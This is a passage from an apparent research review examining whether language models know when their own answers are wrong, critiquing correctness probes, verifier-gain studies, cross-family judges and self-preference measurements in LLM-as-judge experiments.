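Even without an outsider, it's unclear what a correctness probe measures. Models tend to judge their right answers to be right, so a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones could learn to predict the model's opinion of its answer instead. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) shows that activations can contain both kinds of information. Probes trained to predict the right option were more accurate than the models' own answers, and probes trained to predict the option a model would choose were often more than 90% accurate.

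Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether a probe tracks correctness or the model's self-judgement by looking at answers where the two conflict. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on maths problems and on questions about which actor played a given film character. Each model answered every question eight times. When it gave both right and wrong answers, Lu chose one of each at random and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to "yes" or to "no" for both answers.

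The result is four groups of answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on maths, they were:

| | Model says "yes, correct" | Model says "no, incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 2,139 | 168 |
| Wrong answers | 1,719 | 588 |

This pairing by itself controls for question difficulty, because each question contributes one right and one wrong answer. A judge that always said "yes", or that used only difficulty, would be right exactly 50% of the time. The published counts imply that the models' judgments were right 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and subject, which is better than difficulty alone would allow. However, a judge could also do this without any self-knowledge by working out the answer again.

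Lu used a simpler kind of probe, which subtracts the average activations of one group of answers from those of another. The difference defines a direction, and an answer's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Writing $\mu$ for a group's average activations, R and W for right and wrong answers, and Y and N for the model's "yes" and "no", the two directions are

$$D_{\text{judgment}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(\mu_{RY}-\mu_{RN})+(\mu_{WY}-\mu_{WN})\bigr]$$

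$$D_{\text{correct}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(\mu_{RY}-\mu_{WY})+(\mu_{RN}-\mu_{WN})\bigr]$$

The first compares "yes" with "no" separately for right and wrong answers, then averages the two differences. The second compares right with wrong answers separately for "yes" and "no", then averages in the same way. Lu calculated both from activations at the end of each answer, before asking for the judgment.

The test used only the conflicts, which are right answers that the model rejects (RN) and wrong answers that it accepts (WY). A direction that follows correctness should give the rejected right answers higher scores, while one that follows self-judgment should give the accepted wrong answers higher scores. The ranges of AUROC were:

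| Test on conflicts | Judgment direction, predicting judgment | Correctness direction, predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same subject | 0.649–0.915 | 0.219–0.693 |
| From maths to films, or films to maths | 0.572–0.928 | 0.167–0.441 |
| From maths or films to MMLU or TruthfulQA | 0.544–0.823 | 0.206–0.487 |

The judgment direction did better than chance every time, but across all three kinds of test, the correctness direction did so only once, for Llama on maths.

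The same thing happened with a more ordinary probe, built without using the models' judgments by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones. When Lu moved it between maths and films, it gave wrong answers the models had accepted higher scores than right answers they had rejected in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. The probe's scores therefore still tracked self-judgment, even though it was trained only on correctness.

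The activations may still contain information about correctness despite these low scores. When the two signals conflict, correctness and self-judgment are opposites, so an AUROC of 0.167 for one is an AUROC of 0.833 for the other. A direction that reflects both will score below 0.5 for correctness if it reflects self-judgment more strongly. When Lu used all four groups and compared answers to the same question, scores along the correctness direction rose with correctness, but they rose two to four times as much with self-judgment.

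Conflict cases turn a mixed signal into a wrong answer both in this study and in the study of self-probes and external probes. They suit this study better because its aim is to find out which of two influences is stronger.

### Shuffled labels and other checks

To check that the pattern wasn't due to chance, Lu measured the difference between the two AUROCs in each row of the maths and films comparison. The eight differences ranged from 0.138 to 0.761. Lu then shuffled the correctness and judgment labels 100 times before calculating the directions, and left the test answers unchanged. The shuffled differences averaged about zero, and 95% of them fell within 0.15 of zero. All eight real differences were above the range for their own shuffles. Replacing the directions with random ones gave similar results.

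Each comparison had an estimated p-value of about 0.01, the smallest that 100 shuffles can produce. As with the permutation tests of confidence, this makes chance an unlikely explanation, but other factors, such as the length or fluency of an answer, could still explain the differences. Lu therefore removed the effects of answer length and average word probability from the scores. All eight differences remained clearly positive, ranging from 0.180 to 0.751.

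The results apply only to questions that produced both a right and a wrong answer, where the model was confident in both judgments. For OLMo on maths, only 362 of 1,584 eligible pairs passed the confidence test. Choosing confident judgments might strengthen the influence of self-judgment, but it doesn't seem to create it. In a looser analysis that kept uncertain judgments, the difference was positive in 228 of 280 combinations of model, layer and transfer direction, compared with 252 when Lu removed them.

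This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a probe to catch a model's confident mistakes, meaning wrong answers the model accepts. A probe trained on one subject may rate those answers above right ones when applied to another subject. This may be less of a problem for research on self-assessment, which studies the model's judgment itself. The finding also doesn't apply directly to the probes in *Masked by Consensus*, which used only the question, before there was an answer to judge.

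Lu doesn't claim that the judgment signal shows privileged introspective access. The study had no outside judge, and another model might accept and reject the same answers, especially if it was trained on much of the same data.

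## Using judges from the same family and from other families

For a model like Qwen2.5-7B, the obvious outside judge is a larger model from the same family, such as Qwen2.5-14B, which probably has much of the same knowledge and many of the same gaps. If Qwen2.5-7B catches errors of its own that the larger model misses, it is unlikely to be because it knows more about the subject. A Llama judge is a looser control because it differs from Qwen2.5-7B in knowledge, training methods and writing style at once.

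In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of judging: a model on its own answers, on answers from other models in its family, and on answers from other families. They wanted to know when it is worth having a model check answers, and didn't set out to test for self-knowledge. Still, their results look discouraging for self-knowledge, since models gained least from judging themselves.

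### 37 models and nine benchmarks

The study covers 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen are base models, and 21 are post-trained, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions or reason at length. The post-trained models are four from Llama 3, seven from Qwen2.5, six from Qwen3 and four from DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues treat base and post-trained models as separate families, which makes seven families in total.

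Six of the nine benchmarks are existing test sets: school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA), and the science and social science parts of MMLU. The other three each contain 1,000 generated problems, which involve logic formulas, Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, or multiplying two 4×4 matrices.

The judge receives the question and an answer, reasons step by step, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt describes the answer as a student's, so it gives no hint when a model is judging its own work. For each judge, the researchers averaged the results separately for its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families.

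Some of the models labeled cross-family are closely related. The "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same company. Of the four post-trained families, only Llama 3 is clearly separate. In the analyses that include base models, Qwen3-8B judging Qwen3-8B-Base also counts as cross-family, although Qwen3-8B was built from that base model. If shared training matters, putting related models in the cross-family group should shrink the difference between the groups, so the loose labels don't explain that difference, but they do make it harder to tell what using a cross-family judge changes.

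### How verifier gain works

In the use that Lu and colleagues have in mind, software keeps asking a model for new answers until a judge approves one. If it can try as often as it likes, the accuracy of the approved answers approaches the judge's precision, which is the share of approved answers that are right. Verifier gain is that precision minus the answering model's original accuracy. If the answering model is right on a share $a$ of its answers, and the judge approves a share $t$ of the right ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, then

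$$\text{gain}=\frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)f}-a=\frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{a\,t+(1-a)f}$$

A judge at chance approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, so $t=f$ and the gain is zero. This is true whether the judge approves answers at random or approves all of them, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the answering model is. Verifier gain therefore avoids the base-rate problem of raw self-assessment accuracy.

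The gain still depends on the answering model. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the answering model is right 60% of the time, precision is 0.54/0.74, or 73%, and the gain is 0.13. If the answering model is right 90% of the time, precision is 0.81/0.86, or 94%, and the gain from the same judge is only 0.04. Even a perfect judge could raise precision by no more than 0.10 in the second case, because only 10% of the answers are wrong.

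Verifier gain seems to work for its intended purpose. The researchers took the three smallest models from each post-trained family and tested all 144 pairings of answering model and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three.

### Why self-judging gained the least

Among the 21 post-trained models, those that were better at answering questions were generally also more accurate judges. But they approved more wrong answers when the answers were their own or came from a model in the same family. When the answers came from other families, they approved slightly fewer wrong ones.

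Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when the judge came from a different family. More accurate models didn't gain more from self-judging. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from it, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained a little. Post-training improved answering accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. But both families then approved more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-judging, while their gains across families rose.

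This looks like evidence that strong models are bad at judging themselves in particular. However, verifier gain can produce much of the pattern even when a judge treats its own answers like anyone else's. Take a strong model that is right 90% of the time and a weak one that is right 60% of the time. Both approve 90% of right answers, whoever wrote them. The strong model approves 30% of wrong answers and the weak one 60%, again whoever wrote them. Their gains are:

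| Judge | Gain on the strong model's answers | Gain on the weak model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Weak model | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The average gain is 0.08 when the models judge themselves and 0.12 when they judge each other. The strong model gains less from self-judging than the weak one does, but much more from judging the other model. These patterns are the study's main findings about gain, but in this example neither comes from self-knowledge or bias. They arise because the better judge is most useful where there are many errors to catch, and its own answers contain few.

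Even the home advantage $h$ is −0.05 in this example instead of zero, because the strong judge's lead in verifier gain isn't the same on both models' answers. $h$ is exactly zero when calculated from false approvals. So verifier gain is a sensible way to choose a judge for a given model, but a poor test of whether models have special access to their own errors.

### Harder errors and shared errors

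False approvals don't depend on the answering model's accuracy in this mechanical way, so the fact that they rise with skill is better evidence that something goes wrong when models judge their own answers. But they could also rise because better models make errors that are harder for anyone to spot.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models each judge answers from all 15, with four right and four wrong answers per problem from each model where possible. As the answering models got stronger, judges rejected substantially fewer of their wrong answers and approved only slightly more of their right ones. A better judge therefore faces harder errors when it judges its own answers, as in Kadavath and colleagues' grid. A cross-family judge faces errors from a mix of weak and strong models, and that mix changes much less from one judge to the next. As judges improve,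 false approvals could therefore rise in self-judging and fall in cross-family judging, even if no model found errors harder to catch because they were its own.

The rival explanation doesn't fit everything that Lu and colleagues found. Within the DeepSeek family, false approvals of relatives' answers often rose with the size of the judge. The largest model judges only answers from smaller relatives, whose errors should be easier to catch, but it doesn't seem to benefit. Larger judges also rejected fewer right answers, so they may have been more lenient. The family has only four models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

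In a second analysis, the researchers tested whether judges favour answers that resemble their own. They measured how similar two models' solutions were, using 12 post-trained models. When the solutions were more similar, judges gave more false approvals and, across families, gains fell. This could again reflect skill, because two strong models will often write similar, correct solutions and make hard-to-spot errors on the other problems.

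A better version of the test, in the appendix, measures similarity by how predictable the answering model's text is to the judge, minus the average over all judges. A judge therefore counts as similar only if the text is more predictable to it than to the average judge, so the test roughly compares judges on the same answers. False approvals still rose with similarity, both within and across families. Errors being harder to spot can't easily explain that rise, although the analysis doesn't control for the judges' own skill or leniency. A preference for familiar-sounding text might also contribute.

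Similar models may approve each other's mistakes simply because they make the same ones. A judge that answers the question itself and approves any answer that matches its own will approve every wrong answer it would have given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated this kind of judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and in several cases significantly overrated models from its own company. Judges underrated more accurate models because they couldn't credit right answers to questions they got wrong.

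How strongly family predicts shared mistakes depends on the data. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, coming from the same company added only 2 points, while raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5.

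Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how strongly errors correlate between repeated samples from one model, between three sizes of Qwen, and between four models from different developers. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of answers are always wrong on the same questions:

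| Error correlation | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, sampled repeatedly | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Same family | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Different families | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Liu emphasises the averages, which fall steadily from the first row to the last. But on three of the five benchmarks, models from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than unrelated models did. Without AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the averages for same-family and unrelated models are both 0.49. The difference between a model's own samples and those of other models is much clearer, because a model's own samples had the most strongly correlated errors on every benchmark.

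Comparing a model with a judge from the same family can hide real self-knowledge, because the judge shares only some of the model's errors. Suppose a model that solves a problem again repeats 60% of its own errors, while a related model makes the same error 40% of the time. If each approves any answer that matches the one it reaches, the model approves 60% of its own wrong answers and the related model approves 40% of them. Now suppose the model also has some self-knowledge, which lets it reject a quarter of the wrong answers it would otherwise approve. Its false approval rate falls to 45%, which is still higher than the related model's 40%.

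Liu also had one model score 12 of its own candidate answers to each problem. On GPQA, the answer it scored highest was right 26.3% of the time. Choosing the most common of the 12 answers gave 33.3%, and choosing the answer with the most support from four models that each solved the problem separately gave 35.9%. Liu concludes that a model cannot judge its own outputs. But the four models solved the problems instead of scoring candidate answers, so the comparison changes both the judge and the method. To isolate the effect of self-judging, we'd need a different, equally capable model to score the same 12 candidates with the same prompt.

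### Models that check while they solve

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek show small gains partly because these models have usually checked their work before giving a final answer. The researchers searched every solution for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

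Suppose two models each make 30 errors in their first attempt at 100 problems, and each can recognise half of its errors on a second look. The first model takes its second look while solving, fixes 15 errors, and submits the 15 it couldn't recognise. When asked to judge its answers, it finds almost nothing wrong. The second model submits all 30 errors and finds 15 of them when asked to judge its answers. In a test of self-assessment, only the second model would appear able to judge its own work, although both have the same ability.

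A same-family judge controls for part of this, since other Qwen3 models also check their work. The cross-family comparison doesn't, because a Qwen3 model judging Llama's answers sees errors that Llama probably never checked for, and these may be easier to catch.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing four families that differ in many other ways. Writing "wait" also doesn't show that a model checked anything successfully. A more direct test would compare one model with and without extended reasoning, which Qwen3 allows, to see whether self-judging becomes more useful when the model hasn't already checked its answer.

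### Equal answering skill and unequal judging skill

Choosing a judge from the same family doesn't match skill very closely, because the models can differ greatly in size. The same-family average for Qwen2.5-72B covers six models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all smaller than Qwen2.5-72B itself. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, all the other models in the family are larger. Researchers could instead pick models from the family with similar accuracy, but this would match them on how well they answer questions rather than how well they judge answers.

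A model's ability to judge answers can differ from its ability to solve problems, because checking is sometimes easier than solving. Filling in a Sudoku grid takes some searching, but anyone can check a finished one by looking for repeated digits. Matrix multiplication has no such shortcut. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic formulas and the two maths sets than on knowledge questions, where a judge needs much the same facts as the answering model.

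Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at answering questions were generally better at judging answers, but the relationship depended on question difficulty. On medium questions, judging improved steadily with answering skill. On easy questions, extra answering skill made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only beyond a threshold. Two models with equal overall accuracy may therefore judge equally well on one set of questions but not on another.

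*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as both exam candidates and markers. In a mock Thai bar exam, the models and 42 law students wrote essays on three questions, worth 10 points each. The examiners didn't know that any of the candidates were models. The eight models then marked 15 answers that three examiners, A, B and C, had also marked. The models and examiners all had the marking rules and the official answer.

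The "agreement" column below is the average of each model's published correlations with the three examiners. The "lean" column is the researchers' own measure, the average correlation with B and C minus the correlation with A.

| Model | Exam score (of 30) | Agreement | Lean towards B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 20 | 0.68 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 0.64 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 16 | 0.57 | +0.07 |
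| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 12 | 0.30 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 11 | 0.48 | −0.29 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | 0.55 | +0.26 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 9 | 0.27 | +0.30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 0.49 | +0.36 |

Grok had the worst exam score and the strongest lean, so the researchers conclude that choosing judges by exam score would have picked exactly the wrong models. But the lean doesn't measure how well a model marks. The examiners disagreed mainly about three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Examiner A gave these answers 1 or 2 points, while B and C gave them 6 to 8. Both readings of the marking rules were legitimate, so a strong lean mostly shows which examiners a judge agreed with. Grok's lean is large partly because it agreed so little with A.

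The three models that scored highest on the exam also had the highest average agreement as judges. Across all eight models, exam score correlated with agreement at about 0.7 and with the lean at −0.34. The researchers call the negative correlation exploratory, and it isn't statistically significant.

The study still gives some reason to doubt that equal answering skill means equal judging skill. GLM-5 and Minimax both scored 9 in the exam, but GLM-5 agreed with the examiners about twice as well. Grok scored four points lower than DeepSeek in the exam but was the better judge. But there were only 15 answers, from five writers, so each judge's correlation with the examiners has a sampling error of roughly 0.2, and either difference could be due to chance. The task also differed from self-assessment because the judges had the official answer and could mark an essay without knowing the law it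 was about.

### What a tighter control would need

A better outside judge would have the same size and accuracy as the answering model but come from a separate training run. The two 12-billion-parameter models that Kadavath and colleagues compared nearly met this description, although their accuracy on trivia differed.

It is harder to decide how separate the models' training should be. Two training runs on the same data that differ only in their random starting point would produce models with nearly the same knowledge. If each model still judged its own answers better than the other model did, that would be strong evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but a tie wouldn't rule it out. Tests of introspection that compare near-identical models face the same problem. Training on different data allows for a larger advantage, but brings back differences in knowledge.

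Researchers would also need to match the two models on judging skill. They could have both judge answers from a third model and check that they do equally well on easy, medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues' measure of difficulty would suit this, because it is the average success rate of many models and so doesn't depend much on either judge. Each model would then judge its own answers and the other's, with the same prompt. False approvals and AUROC would be better scores for this comparison than verifier gain.

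If no well-matched pair exists, a balanced comparison can partly control for capability. Liu compared panels made of repeated samples from one model with panels made of one sample from each of several models. Averaged over the same four models, both kinds of panel have the same member accuracy. On AIME 2024, the mixed panels were right 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more often. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points. However, on AIME 2024, agreement among one model's samples predicted whether the panel was right better than agreement in the mixed panels did, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher. So agreement among one model's samples can be a useful confidence signal even when adding other models would produce more correct answers.

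Lu and colleagues' grid allows a similar comparison for judges. When false-approval rates are averaged over a whole family, the self-judging and same-family rates cover the same judges and the same answering models, so subtracting one from the other would cancel fixed differences in how lenient the judges are and how hard each model's errors are to spot. In their published results, Lu and colleagues instead plot false approvals against each judge's accuracy and size.

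Such a test needs many wrong answers. With 200 from each of two models and false-approval rates near 50%, the sampling error on the home advantage could be as large as 3.5 percentage points. Reducing it to one point could take about 2,500 wrong answers per model, or 12,500 questions if each model is right 80% of the time.

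## Replacing a model's own wrong answer with another model's

A well-matched outside judge is hard to find, but researchers can keep the same judge and change the answer. They take a question the judge got wrong, record how strongly it favours its own wrong answer, and repeat the test with another model's wrong answer instead. Because the judge and the question stay the same, any systematic difference in the judge's votes must come from the answers.

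This design comes from research on self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own answers when it compares them with others. Developers worry about self-preference because they use models as automatic graders. It also matters for self-assessment, because it leads a model to approve more of its own errors, which could cancel out any self-knowledge the model has. The simplest measures don't show whether a judge chooses its own answers because they are its own, because they are better, or because it can't tell which answer is better.

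### Win rates and answer quality

The obvious measure, how often a judge prefers its own answer to a competitor's, has much the same problem as raw self-assessment accuracy, because a model that writes better answers should win more often.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, while Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own above only 30.2%. But the eight models' combined rankings also placed Opus 5's answers first by a wide margin and Qwen3.5-122B's second to last.

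The researchers then compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other seven judges' rankings of the same answer. Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the others did, and Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own 0.73 places higher. So the two judges favored their own answers by similar amounts, and their win rates differed mainly because Opus 5 wrote better answers.

### Checking votes against correct answers

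*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) controlled for quality by using questions with known answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered maths problems (MATH-500), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+), then compared their own answers with those of seven other models. A judge could pick either answer or call a tie, and it saw each pair in both orders because the order often affects a judge's choice.

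Comparisons are informative when exactly one answer is right. The researchers call it legitimate self-preference when the judge picks its own right answer, and harmful self-preference when it picks its own wrong answer. More accurate models chose their own answers more often, and most of those choices were legitimate. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500, 97% of them were.

However, a model that usually has the right answer could score highly on that percentage by always voting for itself. A better measure is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is the wrong one. For Qwen2.5-72B, this was 86% on MATH-500 and 73% on MMLU. On both datasets, more accurate models tended to have higher rates.

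So strong models make fewer errors, but they are more likely to vote for the errors they do make. They may prefer their own work. They may also be unable to tell which answer is right, because they got these questions wrong themselves, just as a student who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 would mark "54" as correct on anyone's exam.

Human votes raise the same difficulty. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared models' votes with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other one. Random voting would agree with people about half the time in both cases, so it can't explain the gap. But the two answers may have been closer in quality in the pairs that GPT-4 lost, or people may have judged those pairs by standards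 that GPT-4 doesn't share.

### Comparing a judge with a panel

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the standard for the many tasks that have no single right answer. Their score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those answers.

The panel can reverse a conclusion about whether a model favours its own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, it gave its own a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. Compared with Llama's judgement, Qwen appears to favour itself slightly, but the panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had underrated them.

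The panel is an imperfect standard, though. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, it gave the stronger model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% from human raters. But the panel and the humans agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs, and they would have agreed on about 54 by chance with those win rates.

In this study, larger models showed less self-preference. Qwen2.5's score fell from 41.7% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1% for the one with 14 billion. That seems to contradict the finding that stronger models vote for their own wrong answers more often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split bias into two parts in a way that helps to explain the conflict. Suppose the judge's own answer is the better one in a share $a$ of comparisons. The judge votes for itself with average probability $t$ when its answer is better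 and $f$ when it is worse. Then

$$\text{bias}=\underbrace{(1-a)f}_{\text{unearned credit}}-\underbrace{a(1-t)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

This bias is the judge's average vote for itself minus the share of comparisons it deserved to win. A weak model that deserves to win 10% of its comparisons and votes by flipping a coin has a bias of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40. A strong model deserves to win 80%, and votes for itself 95% of the time when it is better and 70% when it is worse. Its bias is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

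The coin-flipper's bias score is four times the strong model's, although it has no preference. The score is high because the coin-flipper loses most comparisons, so most of its random votes for itself are undeserved. Comparing a judge with a panel therefore controls for the quality of the answers but not for the judge's ability to tell them apart.

### Swapping in another model's error

Roytburg and colleagues address this by focusing on $f$, the probability that a judge votes for its own worse answer. Their procedure has four steps:

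1. Find comparisons in which the judge's answer was wrong and a reference model's answer was right. On open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that outside judges preferred the reference answer.
2. Show the judge both answers in both orders and average the probability it gives to its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference answer, and repeat the vote. If several substitutes are available, average over them.
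4. Subtract the vote for the substitute from the vote for the judge's own answer, average over the questions, and test whether the result is above zero.

Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answers an average probability of 0.41 and other models' wrong answers to the same questions 0.39. The excess is only 0.02, so nearly all of the apparent self-preference comes from a general difficulty in spotting wrong answers to these questions. Without the substitute answers, we might have concluded that the judge has a strong harmful preference for itself.

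The researchers reran four earlier experiments this way, including those in both Chen studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. The nine datasets cover maths, programming, exam questions, reading comprehension, following instructions, truthfulness, translation and two kinds of news summary. These are some of the results, with the substitute's vote worked out from the other two columns:

| Judge | Dataset | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for substitute | Excess (points) |
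|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval (instructions) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MMLU | 43.2% | 42.3% | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | CNN (news summaries) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Translation | 42.4% | 39.3% | +3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval (instructions) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
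| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

The top row shows how much the control can change a result. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a self-preference score of 41.7% when Chen, Wang and colleagues compared it with their panel. When the comparison uses a substitute's answers instead, with the same dataset and opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B's votes look random whichever model wrote the answer.

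Gemma-2-9B voted for its own worse answers less often than Qwen2.5-0.5B did, but it was only half as likely to vote for a substitute. Without the control, Gemma would have looked slightly less biased than Qwen.

### What the 89.6% means

Roytburg and colleagues say in their abstract that the confound they discovered could reduce measurement error by 89.6%, their headline figure. In the introduction, they instead describe 89.6% as the share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty.

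The results show that, for each judge and dataset, the researchers subtracted the excess from the original vote and divided the difference by the original vote. In the worked example, this is (0.41 − 0.02)/0.41, or 95%. The average over the 50 results outside news summaries is 89.6%.

The excess is the own-answer vote minus the substitute vote, so this relative drop equals the substitute vote divided by the own-answer vote, or 0.39/0.41. The 89.6% therefore means that judges' votes for other models' wrong answers were, on average, about nine tenths as strong as their votes for their own.

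This finding is weaker than the claim that 90% of self-preference was an illusion. The calculation counts every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as apparent self-preference, including votes expected from random choice. The average also includes judges that preferred the substitutes. Their drops exceed 100% and partly offset strong self-preference elsewhere.

The tests in step 4 are easier to interpret. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 had an excess significantly above zero. If no judge had any preference, we'd expect about three. Self-preference remains after the control in roughly half the cases, though it is often small.

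In the other half, the tests don't always rule out a preference. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH-500, but it was based on only 29 examples and narrowly missed significance.

Tests with substitutes also gave mixed results for a proposed remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before voting. Roytburg and colleagues retested five models with step-by-step reasoning. On MMLU, four of them voted for their own wrong answers more often, but the excess over their votes for the substitutes fell for all five. On MATH-500, the excess rose for three of the five, including from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The samples with and without reasoning had very different sizes, so some of these changes may come from the choice of questions.

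As further evidence that uncertainty drives the votes, the researchers report a correlation of 0.85 between judges' uncertainty about their own answers and their uncertainty about the substitutes. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which doesn't depend on which answer a judge favors. A judge that gave its own wrong answer a 70% chance of being better and the substitute a 30% chance would have the same entropy in both comparisons, despite a large preference for its own answer. The correlation is therefore little evidence for or against self-preference.

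### Whether the two wrong answers match

The method works only if the judge's own wrong answer and the substitute would be equally convincing to an unbiased judge. Step 3 ensures that both lost to the same reference answer, but one may contain a subtle mistake while the other is nonsense.

This is a particular problem for the strongest judges, because their substitutes mostly come from weaker models. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are harder to spot, so a strong judge could vote for its own wrong answers more often than for the substitutes even if it has no preference for its own work. Weak judges have the opposite problem, because their substitutes mostly come from stronger models.

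The results look a lot like this. On MMLU, the excess for Qwen2.5 rises with model size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and finally 19.3 points for the largest. The excess for Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest judges, is well below zero. For news summaries, the substitutes for GPT-4's own summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4 may have preferred these substitutes because they were better than its own summaries, even though they still lost to the reference summary.

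Roytburg and colleagues reply that judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. But they calculated win rates separately for each dataset and reference model. Almost every model wins often against a weak reference model, so some of the correlation may come from the choice of reference model. Similar win rates also don't show that the two models' errors are equally convincing.

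Two further checks in the appendix are more informative. In one, the researchers used only substitutes from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. In the other, they used only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The results below are averages over MATH-500, MBPP+ and MMLU, with standard errors in brackets:

| Excess in points | All substitutes | Two closest models | Same wrong answer |
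|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (3.8) | 7.9 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 3.9 (3.9) | 11.8 (2.4) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 2.1 (3.2) | 13.5 (2.3) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 (1.4) | −6.1 (1.0) | −4.8 (2.1) |

The researchers conclude that their results hold whichever substitutes they use. But for the three large judges, matching on accuracy cuts the excess by a third to two thirds, and only Qwen2.5-72B's is still about two standard errors above zero. We'd expect this if weaker substitutes had inflated the original figures, although the estimates are noisy.

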